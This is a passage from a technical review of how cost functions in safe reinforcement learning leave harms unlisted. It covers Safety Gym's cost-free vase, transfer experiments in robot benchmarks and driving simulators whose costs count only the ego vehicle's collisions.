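Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms on all 18 environments. The cost budget was 25, so a robot could average 25 unsafe steps out of 1,000. PPO and TRPO, which are standard reinforcement learning algorithms that improve a policy in small updates, ignored the cost. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add a penalty for cost, scaled by a multiplier, to enforce the budget. CPO (constrained policy optimization) also enforces the budget, but it recalculates its penalty from scratch at every update. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three runs for each combination of algorithm and environment.

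Three figures summarize each algorithm, all relative to PPO. *Return* is the reward per episode at the end of training. *Violation* is the amount by which the final cost exceeds 25, so 0 means within budget and 1 means as far over budget as PPO. *Cost rate* is the average cost per step over all of training, so it includes harm done while the agent was still learning.

| Algorithm | Return, all 18 | Violation, all 18 | Cost rate, all 18 | Return, level 1 | Violation, level 1 | Cost rate, level 1 |
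|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 | 1.127 | 1.225 | 0.995 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 | 0.354 | 0.034 | 0.299 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 | 0.509 | 0.024 | 0.336 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 | 0.946 | 0.757 | 0.725 |

The multiplier methods removed at least about 97% of the excess cost, but earned between a quarter and a half of PPO's return. CPO kept most of the return but stayed well above the cost limit, which surprised Ray and colleagues because an earlier paper had found CPO better than the multiplier methods.

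None of these figures can show damage to an object with no assigned cost. Return measures progress toward goals and goals reached. Violation and cost rate both come from the cost function, which is zero for the vase at level 1. Two policies that reach the same number of goals and spend the same number of steps in hazards would therefore have identical figures, even if the first shoves the vase aside in every episode and the second never touches it. If shoving the vase makes the first policy slightly faster, it ranks higher, because Ray and colleagues rank one agent above another when it has a higher return and no higher cost rate.

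"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" defends the cost rate on the grounds that "a lower cost rate means that fewer unsafe things happened". This is true only of the unsafe things that Safety Gym assigns a cost, and only roughly, because several contacts in one step count as one.

Vases do have a cost in the level 2 Goal task, but the published figures combine it with the cost of hazards, so a reader can't tell whether an agent met its budget by avoiding both or by hitting more vases and entering fewer hazards.

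Logs can also mislead. When the vase switch is off, the cost calculation creates no entry for vase contacts. Horizon Robotics' *Source code for alf.environments.suite_safety_gym* (2020), which connects Safety Gym to a different training library, needs every step to return the same set of entries, so it fills the missing ones with zeros. A researcher who uses it for the level 1 Goal task will get a log with a vase contact cost of 0 at every step, even if the robot pushes the vase around for the whole episode.

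### An experiment with the free vase

A researcher could measure the unlisted harm with small changes to the existing code. In the level 1 Goal task, they would turn on the vase switch so that the environment reports vase contacts, but use only the hazard cost in training. They would train one agent with no cost limit and others with progressively tighter budgets, then compare how often each agent touches the vase and how far the vase ends up from where it started. Contacts that rise as the budget tightens would show that harm has moved to the vase (displacement), while falling contacts would show that the agents' caution has spread to it.

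There are reasons to expect either result. The code keeps objects a minimum distance apart when it lays out an arena, so the vase usually stands on hazard-free floor. A robot that avoids hazards does a larger share of its driving on that floor, so it should encounter the vase more often per meter traveled.

However, the constrained agents in the baseline results got much less done. Doggo was the most extreme case, with returns relative to PPO of 0.0 under PPO-Lagrangian and 0.054 under TRPO-Lagrangian. A robot that barely makes progress may also hit few vases. Under the simple definition, this would count as a spread of caution, but the effect would disappear once a better algorithm got the robot moving. The experiment should therefore report contacts per meter driven and per goal reached, as well as total contacts.

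To estimate how often a robot would hit the vase if it ignored it, the researcher could also mark an empty patch of floor the size of a vase, leave the patch out of the lidar readings, and count how often the robot crosses it. If the robot hits the real vase about as often, it is probably ignoring the vase. If it hits the vase less often, it is steering around it to some extent, perhaps only because contact slows the robot down slightly.

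The robot has separate lidar readings for hazards and vases, and no single reading that means "object ahead", so I would not expect it to treat a vase as another hazard. Training on the hazard cost teaches the network to turn away when a hazard reading is high. This does not carry over to the vase readings, which are different inputs with their own weights. A robot with a camera might be different, because two objects can look alike in an image.

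### Newer suites still name events

Safety-Gymnasium keeps Safety Gym's hazards, vases, pillars and gremlins, and adds costs for crossing a boundary wall and for moving too fast. According to its *Safe Velocity* page, the speed cost is 1 on any step when the robot exceeds half the top speed that a trained agent reached.

Exceeding a speed limit is still a named event, but the limit could also protect unlisted objects, as with the robot that chose between two speeds. Putting vases with no assigned cost in an arena with a speed limit would test this directly.

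Ji and colleagues write that touching or moving a vase incurs a cost. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *FreeGeom* page, however, the level 2 Goal task by default assigns a cost only for contact and for the vase's speed, so a vase left at rest in the wrong place incurs no cost.

Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025), in *HASARD*, built six environments on the video game Doom, in which the agent sees only a first-person image. Each environment has one cost:

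- carrying more than the weight limit
- picking up poison
- harming neutral characters
- standing on lava
- taking damage from a fall
- harming bystanders or itself when blowing up barrels

Some of these costs grow with the damage, so a longer fall incurs a higher cost. The costs for harming characters also cover more cases than a contact cost would. In the barrel environment, the agent can hurt a bystander by shooting a barrel nearby or by setting off a chain of explosions. The cost applies to the injury itself, so the designers don't have to list each route. This rules out many nearest unblocked strategies, but the designers still have to decide whose injuries count.

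CRAX's graded costs are just as tied to named events. For a circular hazard of radius r, a robot at distance d from the center incurs a cost proportional to max(0, 1 − d/r), which is highest at the center and falls to zero at the edge. The grading gives the agent more information about hazards but none about anything else.

CRAX's Goal task has two types of hazard, one solid and one that the robot can drive through, and no vases. Leaving out the zero-cost vase simplifies the task but also removes a way to detect unlisted harm. In other respects CRAX would suit the vase experiment well, because its constrained agents can stay active. In one episode plotted by Tomilin and colleagues, an unconstrained agent reaches 33 goals by cutting through hazards, and a constrained one reaches 31 while going around most of them. If that arena contained zero-cost vases, inactivity could not explain a low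 number of contacts with them.

### Whether constraints only relocate the problem

Ray and colleagues anticipated the objection that somebody still has to write the cost function, and that a mistake in it can make the agent unsafe. On this view, constrained reinforcement learning moves the problem of specifying what people want from the reward to the cost. The vase that carries no cost illustrates this objection well.

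Part of their reply is the proposal, described earlier, to learn cost functions from human data. They also conjecture that keeping reward and cost separate makes safety requirements easier to learn and helps agents meet them more reliably. Learning algorithms generally need less data when they exploit a problem's structure, because they search a smaller set of solutions. Ray and colleagues think that dividing instructions into things to do and things not to do provides useful structure.

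They also conjecture that a learned cost function will transfer between tasks better than a learned reward function, since a reward for assembling one product may be useless for assembling another.

This is plausible for the harms the cost function covers, and reusing it would save designers a lot of work. But its omissions transfer too. If the people who labeled the training examples never saw a broken vase, the robot may ignore vases in every later task. A new task can also introduce harms that couldn't occur in the old one. A robot that only drives can't drop anything on someone's foot, so a cost function learned from driving has no examples of that harm. The reply answers the complaint that handwritten rules are laborious and crude better than it answers the complaint that any list will be incomplete.

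Ray and colleagues didn't test either conjecture, but they proposed two experiments on transfer, one that changes only the safety requirements and one that changes only the task. OpenAI listed transfer and learned costs among the open problems when it announced the suite.

Moving an agent from level 1 to level 2 of the Goal task is an example of the first experiment. The agent has already trained for millions of steps in which hitting a vase incurred no cost, and it has to change its behavior when vases start to incur one. Tomilin and colleagues tried a more drastic version in CRAX, training agents on the hardest level with no cost at all and then continuing with a constrained algorithm. This beat training with the constraint from the start in only one of the four environments they compared. In another, where a robotic arm reaches for a target among hazards, three of the four algorithms ended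 up over the cost budget.

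## Whether avoiding named hazards carries over to others in robot tests

Ray and colleagues conjectured that a learned cost function would transfer between tasks. In several later experiments, researchers trained a robot in one setting and counted its unsafe events in another. The evidence these experiments provide about unlisted harm depends on what changed between training and testing.

Suppose a robot learns to avoid puddles while fetching cups from a kitchen. It could then be tested with puddles in different places (a new layout), with plates to stack among the puddles instead of cups to fetch (a new task), or with a vase it was never penalized for breaking in training (a new hazard). Only the test with the vase bears directly on unlisted harm, because a robot that has learned what puddles look like can avoid them in any kitchen and during any task without avoiding vases.

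### Instinct networks

Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, trained a separate network to keep a robot out of hazards and then reused it in new tasks. The main policy network proposes an action, a_P. The "instinct" network receives the robot's observations and the proposed action, and it produces an action of its own, a_I, along with a number m between 0 and 1. The robot then carries out

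m a_P + (1 − m) a_I

so the policy has full control when m is 1 and the instinct has full control when m is 0.

The instinct learned in a modified version of Safety Gym's Goal task. A policy first learned to reach goals in an arena without hazards. Grbic and Risi then froze that policy, added 24 hazard circles and trained the instinct with this reward at each step:

15 m r (1 − 100h)

Here r is the reward for progress toward the goal, and h is 1 inside a hazard and 0 elsewhere. While the robot is making progress, the instinct's reward is highest when it doesn't interfere with the policy on safe floor. The instinct receives a large penalty if it leaves the policy in control inside a hazard.

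Next, they attached the finished instinct to an untrained policy and trained that policy on two other tasks. Buttons had eight randomly placed hazards, and Push had a grid of 20 hazards between the robot and the box. Each training run lasted about 64,500 episodes. On Buttons, the median across ten runs was 608 hazard collisions per run, or roughly one per hundred episodes. Without the instinct, a policy that had practiced Goal with hazards collided more often, and a policy starting from scratch collided most often. The instinct made the robot move more carefully on Buttons, which slightly lowered its reward.

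This is good evidence of transfer to new layouts and new tasks. But the hazards were the same circles throughout, and the robot sensed them the same way. Grbic and Risi explicitly assume that the set of unsafe states doesn't change between tasks.

In the Buttons task, pressing the wrong button was a possible new hazard, because this experiment penalized the robot only for entering the circles. Counting wrong presses with and without the instinct would have shown whether the instinct made the robot more careful about anything besides the circles.

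*SafeLoop* (2026) tests similar transfer in robots that handle objects. Its safety module, which decides when to undo a risky movement, was trained on one set of tasks and then run on others with new layouts and patterns of contact. The network that predicts risk for the module was trained on data from four sets of tasks, so only part of the system was new to the other tasks.

### Constraints written in English

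In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020) built HazardWorld, a benchmark where each episode comes with a written rule. Some rules set a budget, such as walking on lava at most five times. Others set a minimum distance from something, or forbid an action only after an earlier event, such as stepping on water after stepping on grass. Crowdworkers wrote 984 rules for a grid game and 2,381 for a version based on Safety Gym.

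The agent's constraint interpreter reads the rule, marks the forbidden squares in view and estimates how many violations the rule allows. Its policy network uses this information to choose actions. The agent can then learn a new task without relearning what the rules mean.

For the test, Yang and colleagues held back a fifth of the written rules, generated new maps and changed the rewards. In the grid game, for example, a key that added 3 points in training now subtracted 3. The agent received no cost signal during the test. It earned up to 11 times as much reward as the comparison methods, and its violations were lower by a factor of up to 1.8.

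However, only the wording of the rules was new. The possible constraints were the same as in training, so the test had no new kinds of hazard and no new combinations of hazard and rule. For example, an agent that had learned to stay off lava received the same rule in different words.

Training in HazardWorld may even discourage agents from extending caution to hazards that a rule doesn't name. The grid game contains lava, water and grass, but each episode penalizes only what its rule forbids. An agent with a rule about lava therefore learns that it can walk through water without penalty. This is correct behavior for an agent that should follow rules exactly, but it means the agent won't avoid water when the user forgets to mention it.

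Written rules make the list easier to extend, since a user can type a sentence instead of writing code. This helps only if the interpreter can connect the words to the object they describe. One test would be to withhold every rule about grass during training and then ask the agent to avoid grass.

### SafeVLA's five household risks

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied constrained reinforcement learning to a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The robot worked in simulated homes, where it had to find an object, pick one up, or do both. The cost function covered five categories:

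| Category | What incurs a cost |
|---|---|
| Corner | Colliding with something in a confined space |
| Blind spot | Hitting an object that the robot saw earlier but can't see now |
| Fragile collection | Disturbing a tightly packed group of movable objects |
| Critical point | Dislodging something unstable, such as a knife on a table edge |
| Dangerous equipment | Touching an item on a list of dangerous objects, such as a gas canister |

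Some of these categories cover more than their names suggest. The simulator finds critical points by pushing every object with a force of about 0.2 newtons and flagging those that move too far, so nobody has to list the unstable objects in advance. The code for fragile collections checks how close together objects are, but not whether they can break.

The list still has gaps. Under the published definitions, a robot incurs no cost for driving into a sturdy vase that stands alone in the middle of a room, in full view. The vase isn't in a corner, a blind spot or a group, and it is neither unstable nor dangerous.

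Zhang and colleagues compared their constrained policy with FLaRe, which starts from the same model but trains only for success at the task:

| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, constrained | Cost, FLaRe | Cost, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 0.822 | 0.865 | 12.356 | 1.854 |
| Pick up an object | 0.912 | 0.928 | 7.076 | 0.372 |
| Find and pick up | 0.605 | 0.637 | 43.364 | 8.084 |

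Across the three tasks, the constraint cut the total cost by 83.58% and success rose slightly, so inactivity can't explain the result, though it might for some of the Safety Gym baselines. On the hardest task, however, FLaRe's training had made the robot much less safe than the starting model, which had a cost of 13.97 but succeeded only 14% of the time. The constrained policy's cost was still about 42% lower than the starting model's.

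### What changed in SafeVLA's tests

The test homes were new to the robot, so even the main results involve new layouts. Zhang and colleagues also changed the colors of walls and floors, the lighting, and the materials of objects. With all three changes at once, cost rose from 1.854 to 3.212 when finding objects and from 0.372 to 0.406 when picking them up. On the combined task it rose from 8.984 to 12.496. (The paper gives the starting cost of the combined task as 8.084 in one table and 8.984 in another.)

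Costs were higher in two of the tasks when only the colors changed, at 1.816 for picking up and 15.337 for the combined task. All of these figures are well below FLaRe's costs in ordinary conditions. They show that the robot can usually avoid the five kinds of risk when a home looks different, but they don't cover any other kind of risk.

Another test used unfamiliar goals and instructions that made success almost impossible. The constrained policy had an average cost of 2.20, compared with 71.68 for FLaRe and 14.63 for the starting model. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that the policy's safety doesn't depend on succeeding at the task. They also observe that the robot often moves very little when it can't find a way forward. Moving less would also protect a lone vase, so this behavior probably reduces unlisted harm, but the cost function doesn't measure that harm.

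In an experiment that comes closer to testing new hazards, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy in simplified one-room scenes without the risky arrangements of objects, then tested it in the usual homes. Its cost for finding objects was 5.01, compared with 1.854 after full training, and its success rate was 0.645, compared with 0.865. The cost was less than half of FLaRe's, so some hazard avoidance may have carried over from the simple rooms. But the policy had also never been trained in a home with several rooms, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. The cost function also still covered all five hazard categories, even though the training scenes left out examples of them.

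None of SafeVLA's tests measured a hazard outside the five categories, though the project includes a tool that might help find one. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 structured logs of unsafe events and asked it to describe and classify them, with an option for incidents that didn't fit the list. They suggest that a language model could discover unsafe patterns that handwritten rules miss, but every example they give falls into one of the five categories.

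*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) developed this idea further. A vision-language model scores each camera image against written safety criteria, which on the SafeVLA benchmark are the same five categories. Training rewards progress only when a safe continuation seems possible. Otherwise, the policy learns to return to safety. Across five benchmarks, ShieldVLA reduced cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 0.13.

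Tayal and Nambi also describe a way to add to the list. When the criteria rate an unsafe image as safer than a safe one, a larger model proposes a new criterion that would tell the two apart. The new criterion can catch a harm the original criteria missed, but only if the labels already mark that episode as unsafe.

### Robots that refuse dangerous instructions

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) paired safe tasks with dangerous ones that need almost the same movements in *HazardArena*, such as placing a power bank on a tray versus on a cooktop. They trained four vision-language-action models on only the safe tasks. As the models became more skilled, they also carried out more of the dangerous versions. By the end, π0 completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones.

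This shows that a robot doesn't learn which tasks to refuse by becoming competent at safe ones. The training included no refusals, so the result can't show whether learning to refuse one hazard helps a robot refuse another.

Chen and colleagues then added training examples in which the robot approaches the scene and returns to a resting position. π0's rate of completing dangerous tasks fell to 4%, and its rate on safe tasks did not drop. On a real robot arm, the rate for dangerous tasks fell from 39.6% to 0.4%. But the examples covered the same kinds of hazard as the test. Most of the remaining failures in simulation came from pairs of tasks that looked or sounded alike, such as handing a baby a safe object or a dangerous one. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training partly taught the robot to match surface patterns, which is reason to doubt that its refusals would extend to an unfamiliar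 hazard.

*ROBOSHACKLES* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same six categories of harm to people, from injured hands to electrical hazards, for training and testing. Teaching one model to stay still in dangerous scenes cut its unsafe actions from 98.92% to 9.67%, but this result too covers only the kinds of hazard used in training.

Another defense in HazardArena used a general vision-language model rather than a list. The model received the instruction and a camera image, and judged whether the robot's next step could cause harm. It flagged every electrical, fire and privacy hazard and 73% to 93% of chemical, food and personal ones, but none of the hazards to property. In one example, it classed throwing away valuables as harmless and allowed the robot to do it. It also raised false alarms in a third of the safe scenes in the fire category.

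A general notion of harm can cover hazards that a robot's designers didn't name, but it also has gaps. The judge got its knowledge from general training on images and text, so its success is not evidence that a limit on fires makes a robot more careful about electricity.

### Tightening one limit and watching another cost

The most informative experiment on displacement and the spread of caution again uses Safety Gym's vases. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) trained the Car robot on the level 2 Goal task in Safety-Gymnasium, with separate limits for time in hazards, contact with vases and the speed of moving vases. The limits are inputs to the policy, so one trained network can run under many combinations of limits. The method penalizes the part of an episode's cost that exceeds the limit.

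In the results below, the limit on vase contact is always 0:

| Hazard limit | Vase-speed limit | Return | Hazard cost | Vase-contact cost | Vase-speed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 13.30 | 12.57 | 0.98 | 6.76 |
| 0 | 25 | 6.58 | 2.36 | 0.87 | 5.16 |
| 25 | 0 | 2.36 | 5.89 | 0.29 | 1.52 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.33 | 2.66 | 0.34 | 1.67 |

Compared with keeping both limits loose, tightening only the hazard limit lowers hazard cost from 12.57 to 2.36, as intended. It also lowers vase-speed cost from 6.76 to 5.16, but vase contact barely changes. Tightening only the vase-speed limit carries over much more clearly, lowering hazard cost from 12.57 to 5.89 even though the hazard limit is still loose.

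Both changes look like spreading caution by the simple definition, but the robot also gets much less done. When the hazard limit tightens, return halves, and vase-speed cost per point of return rises from about 0.51 to 0.78. When the vase-speed limit tightens, hazard cost per point of return rises from about 0.95 to 2.5. The robot does less total damage mainly because it makes less progress, and it does more damage per unit of progress. Return is only a rough measure of activity, though, since a long detour also lowers it.

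The fall in vase-speed cost might also be chance, since the results come from five training runs and the 95% intervals for 6.76 and 5.16 overlap. With the vase-speed limit at 0, both vase costs rise very slightly when the hazard limit is tightened, but the rise is well within the noise.

More importantly, vases were always a listed hazard. The limit on vase contact stayed at 0 in all four rows, and the network had learned to avoid vases when their limits were tight. Some of that avoidance could have carried over to the looser settings. The experiment shows that a limit on one cost can greatly change another, but it can't show what happens to a cost that training leaves out completely.

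*MDPO* (2026) also compares training a robot hand with two limits and with only one. One limit covers the total cost of an episode and the other covers the cost at each step, so the comparison concerns the timing of harm, not its kind.

### Costs that the learner never receives

In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), the learner doesn't know the constraints and has to imitate safe behavior from expert examples. The benchmark's cost function is then used to measure the results. On Safety-Gymnasium's level 1 Goal task with the Point robot, the method had a cost of 36.93 on a pessimistic estimate, compared with 51.36 for an unconstrained agent. Its reward fell from 27.26 to 3.42, so inactivity could again account for much of the improvement.

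Four other methods did worse than the unconstrained agent on that task, with costs between 63 and 79. On a different task, all five methods cut cost by more than half. These results show that a learner can reduce a harm without receiving a cost for it, but that trying to infer the constraint can also make the harm worse. However, the expert examples contained information about the hazard that the researchers measured.

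### The missing experiment

None of these studies measures how a kind of harm left out of a robot's training altogether changes as the limit on penalized harms tightens. They therefore provide no direct evidence that teaching robots to avoid named hazards protects against others or makes them worse.

Researchers could use existing benchmarks to test whether avoiding named hazards carries over to others. They could train a SafeVLA policy on four of its five categories and count violations in the fifth, then repeat this for each category. In HazardArena, they could teach refusals for six kinds of hazard and test the seventh. With the CRAX tasks of Tomilin and colleagues, they could limit only speed and see whether the robot also hits fewer obstacles. Each test would need the same controls for inactivity as the experiment with the free vase.

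Avoidance would probably carry over better to some hazard categories than to others. Leaving blind spots out of SafeVLA's cost function might do little harm, because a robot that drives carefully around corners should also hit fewer things behind it. Leaving out dangerous equipment might do more harm, because nothing in the other four categories would train a robot not to pick up a saw, even if it steered perfectly.

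## Driving costs that count only the ego vehicle's collisions

Cost functions in driving research are usually short lists of named events, like those in Safety Gym. Most of these lists cover only what happens to the *ego vehicle*, the one that the policy under study controls. They leave out many harms to other road users, such as when the ego vehicle causes a crash two cars behind it without being hit itself.

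### MetaDrive's default cost

MetaDrive is a driving simulator for training and testing such policies. According to MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, a page of its documentation, the default cost function makes three checks at every step, in this order:

| Check | Cost |
|---|---|
| Has the ego left the road? | 1 |
| If not, has it crashed into another vehicle? | 1 |
| If not, has it crashed into an object, such as a cone or warning triangle? | 1 |

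If the answer to all three is no, the cost is 0. The maximum cost per step is 1, so an ego that leaves the road and hits a car in the same step incurs the same cost as one that clips a cone. The cost also doesn't depend on speed or on who hit whom.

The settings also include a cost of 1 for hitting a person, but the cost function in MetaDriveEnv, the basic environment, never uses it, so hitting a pedestrian there has no cost. The documentation does list hitting a pedestrian among the events that end an episode, and the ego vehicle earns no further reward after an episode ends early. According to MetaDrive, the cost function is almost the same in ScenarioEnv, which replays recorded trajectories, but the reward there does subtract 1 for hitting a person.

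All three checks read the ego vehicle's flags, so the function doesn't account for what happens to other vehicles unless the ego hits them. This is only the default, and the documentation explains how users can write their own cost function.

### Harm without contact

Suppose the ego vehicle changes lanes into a narrow gap, and the driver behind swerves and hits a third car. The ego vehicle's cost is 0, although it would have been 1 if the ego vehicle had knocked over a traffic cone instead.

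Limiting the ego's collisions could make such crashes more or less common. If the ego learns to drive more slowly and leave longer gaps, it will probably cause fewer of them, as with the robot that chose between two speeds. But it might also learn to swerve into the next lane when it meets an obstacle, because braking sometimes gets it hit from behind. If the swerve forces another driver off the road, the ego has stayed within its collision limit by causing a crash that the limit doesn't count.

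The default cost also omits braking that the ego vehicle forces on others and the delay it causes by blocking them. Several constrained agents in Safety Gym stayed within their cost budgets partly by making less progress on their tasks. A car that does the same on a highway delays the traffic behind it, and researchers have begun to measure this effect. MetaDrive's reward includes a small speed bonus that discourages this, but the bonus depends only on the ego vehicle's own speed.

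Traffic researchers already have a formula that covers forced braking. MOBIL, a model of how people change lanes, allows a simulated driver to move over only if the car behind in the new lane won't have to brake harder than a set limit. The move must also satisfy

own gain + p × (new follower's change + old follower's change) > threshold

where each term is a change in acceleration and p is the driver's politeness. Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, use MOBIL for the human drivers in their simulations. Their moderate driver has a politeness of 0.3, a threshold of 0.1 m/s² and a braking limit of 6 m/s².

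Suppose a lane change would gain this driver 1 m/s², make the new follower brake at 3 m/s² and gain the old follower 0.5 m/s². With a politeness of 0.3, the sum is 1 + 0.3 × (−3 + 0.5) = 0.25, so the driver changes lanes. The conservative driver, with a politeness of 1 and a braking limit of 2 m/s², stays in its lane. Both simulated drivers take account of the braking they force on others, but MetaDrive's default cost doesn't count the braking that the ego vehicle forces on others.

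### How a collision divides the harm

When the ego does hit another vehicle, the default cost is 1 however badly each side comes off. Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025), in *How to Brake?*, use a measure that gives each vehicle its own share. If vehicles with masses m₁ and m₂ collide at relative speed v, then

harm to vehicle 1 = v² × m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)

harm to vehicle 2 = v² × m₁ / (m₁ + m₂)

If a 10-tonne ego vehicle strikes a 1-tonne car at a relative speed of 10 m/s, the harm to the ego vehicle is 100 × 1/11, or about 9, and the harm to the car is 100 × 10/11, or about 91. The two always add up to v², so the masses affect only how the harm is divided.

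A cost that counted only harm to the ego could therefore lead a heavy vehicle to choose the more harmful of two collisions. Suppose the ego can't stop in time and has to hit either the small car at 10 m/s or another 10-tonne truck at 5 m/s. Hitting the truck would do 12.5 of harm to each vehicle, for a total of 25. Hitting the car would do 100 in total but only 9 to the ego, so an ego that minimized its own harm would hit the car. MetaDrive's cost is 1 for either collision, so the choice would depend on the reward.

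The omission matters less for a light vehicle. If the 1-tonne car were the ego vehicle, its own harm would be 91% of the total, and minimizing that harm would also protect the truck's driver.

The formula is only a rough guide to injury. Wang and colleagues use relative speed because studies have found that it correlates strongly with the severity of drivers' injuries. But if the truck and the car stuck together after the impact, the truck's speed would change by about 0.9 m/s and the car's by about 9.1 m/s. A measure based on the square of each vehicle's speed change would make the car's harm 100 times the truck's, compared with 10 times under the formula. The formula also does not include the number of occupants, so it gives the same harm for a full bus as for an empty one of equal mass.

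### Braking with a vehicle behind

Wang and colleagues applied their measure to three vehicles driving in a line. The front vehicle brakes as hard as it can, and a radio message warns the other two. In the main test, the middle vehicle, the ego, starts braking after 0.5 seconds and the last one after 0.8 seconds. The last vehicle also brakes as hard as it can, so only the ego can choose how hard to brake.

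If the ego brakes at its limit, the last vehicle often runs into it, because the ego starts braking sooner and can brake harder. Wang and colleagues trained the ego to reduce the total harm to all three vehicles, with extra penalties for short gaps and jerky braking. The final system predicts the total harm from the learned policy and from the best constant braking force, then uses whichever does less. They ran 10,000 random scenarios with speeds of 18 to 22 m/s and gaps of only 5 to 10 meters:

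| Ego's braking | Scenarios with a collision | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 93.91% | 33.59 |
| Best constant force | 85.20% | 9.88 |
| Learned with SAC, plus fallback | 58.96% | 5.70 |
| Learned with PPO, plus fallback | 59.74% | 5.62 |

SAC and PPO are two training algorithms. With either one, the system did about 83% less harm than maximum braking.

Wang and colleagues call maximum braking "non-ethical", but it is a fixed rule, not a policy trained on an ego-only cost. Such a policy might have done well here because the ego vehicle is between the other two. Every possible collision involves it, so MetaDrive's cost function would count them all.

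Minimizing only the ego vehicle's own harm would have been almost the same as minimizing the total harm. The three vehicles weigh 4.5, 5.5 and 5.9 tonnes from front to back, so the ego vehicle suffers 45% of the harm in a collision with the vehicle in front and 52% in one with the vehicle behind. Much of the improvement probably comes from taking the vehicle behind into account at all.

A better test would surround the ego vehicle with vehicles of different masses. If a 10-tonne ego vehicle had a 1-tonne car in front and a 10-tonne truck behind, it would suffer 9% of the harm in a collision with the car and 50% in a collision with the truck. A policy trained only on harm to the ego vehicle would tend to brake too gently and hit the car. Comparing that policy with one trained on total harm would show how much it matters to leave out harm to the other vehicles.

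### Missing attributes and badly weighted ones

Omissions like these have a long history in driving research. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and examined 10 of them in detail. They list eight attributes that a full measure of driving might include:

- progress toward the destination
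- time spent driving
- collisions
- obeying the law
- fuel consumption
- wear on the vehicle
- the passengers' experience
- effects on the world outside the vehicle

The last of these includes effects on people in other cars, pedestrians, cyclists, the public body that maintains the roads, and the climate.

One of their eight checks for a reward function is to look for missing attributes. If a reward leaves out an outcome, the agent has no incentive to account for it. For example, a reward for progress that omits the passengers' experience may produce a car that accelerates hard and jerks them around. Similarly, a reward that omits the effects on other drivers could produce a car that makes a driver in the next lane brake.

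Knox and colleagues treat a missing attribute as a warning that calls for a closer look. The obvious remedy is to add the attribute. For cases where a designer can't add every missing attribute, they mention an earlier proposal to penalize the agent's impact on its environment in general, though they think this could have some of the same problems as rewarding behavior that only tends to lead to good results.

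Another check is whether two attributes count the same harm. A collision penalty and a penalty for repair costs, for example, both include damage to the ego vehicle. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to other objects, and repairs to the ego vehicle, then counting the repairs only once. The split would also show how much of the penalty is for harm to anyone outside the ego vehicle.

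Public statistics on autonomous vehicle safety are narrow too. Miles per collision, miles per fatality and miles per disengagement (when a car leaves autonomous mode or a safety driver takes over) each track one kind of bad event. None of them would count a crash that the car caused between two other vehicles.

Another finding in the review is mainly about penalties that are too small. Knox and colleagues compared a drive that ends in a crash halfway to the destination with leaving the car parked. They could score both outcomes under 9 of the reward functions, and 7 of those gave the crash the higher score. They mention low penalties for collisions in the work they reviewed. If a reward function penalizes a crash but still ranks it above staying parked, the harm is on the list but its weight is too low.

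MetaDrive's default reward has the same flaw. The ego vehicle gets 1 point for each unit of distance along the lane, but on a step when it hits another vehicle, it gets −5 instead. If the units are meters, a car that crashes after 100 meters scores about 95 points, and a parked car scores 0.

A budget on the ego vehicle's collisions can correct a collision weight that is too low, but it can't prevent a crash between two other cars because that crash isn't counted.

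Knox and colleagues also calculated the crash rate above which each of nine reward functions scores staying parked higher than driving. Even the lowest of these rates was about 2,000 times their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the US. One of the reward functions came from a racing video game, and they say it shouldn't be judged by the standards of real roads.

### What newer reward designs include

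Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that many recent papers still use one flat penalty for any collision, so that a slow bump costs as much as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Others have added detail:

| Addition | What changes |
|---|---|
| Who or what the ego hits | Hitting some road users costs more than hitting others |
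| Damage | The penalty grows with the damage that the simulator calculates |
| The ego's speed | The penalty grows with the square of the ego's speed at impact |
| Near misses | Coming close to a collision has a cost |
| Time to collision | The ego incurs a cost when a crash is only moments away at current speeds |

Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining a collision penalty with a continuous penalty for risky driving, indicated for example by a short time to collision. The collision penalty could depend on severity and on who was hit.

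Most of these additions help people outside the ego vehicle. A higher penalty for hitting a pedestrian reflects that the pedestrian suffers most, and a penalty for near misses discourages some of the maneuvers that force others to brake. But each addition still measures an interaction between the ego vehicle and another road user. If the ego vehicle cuts in and the driver behind hits a third car while avoiding it, none of these additions counts that crash.

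The speed-based penalty can also fail to reflect the ego's part in causing a collision. The formula in the review is −x × (speed² + 0.5), where speed is the ego's own speed and x sets the size of the penalty. If the ego stops in a fast lane and a car hits it at 30 m/s, the ego's speed is 0 and it receives the smallest possible penalty, −0.5x. Using relative speed, as Wang and colleagues do, would avoid this.

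### Counting other drivers' interests

Another approach gives other road users a direct place in the reward. Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, borrowed a measure from psychology called *social value orientation*, the weight a person gives to others' interests relative to their own. They write it as an angle φ:

total reward = cos φ × ego's reward + sin φ × others' reward

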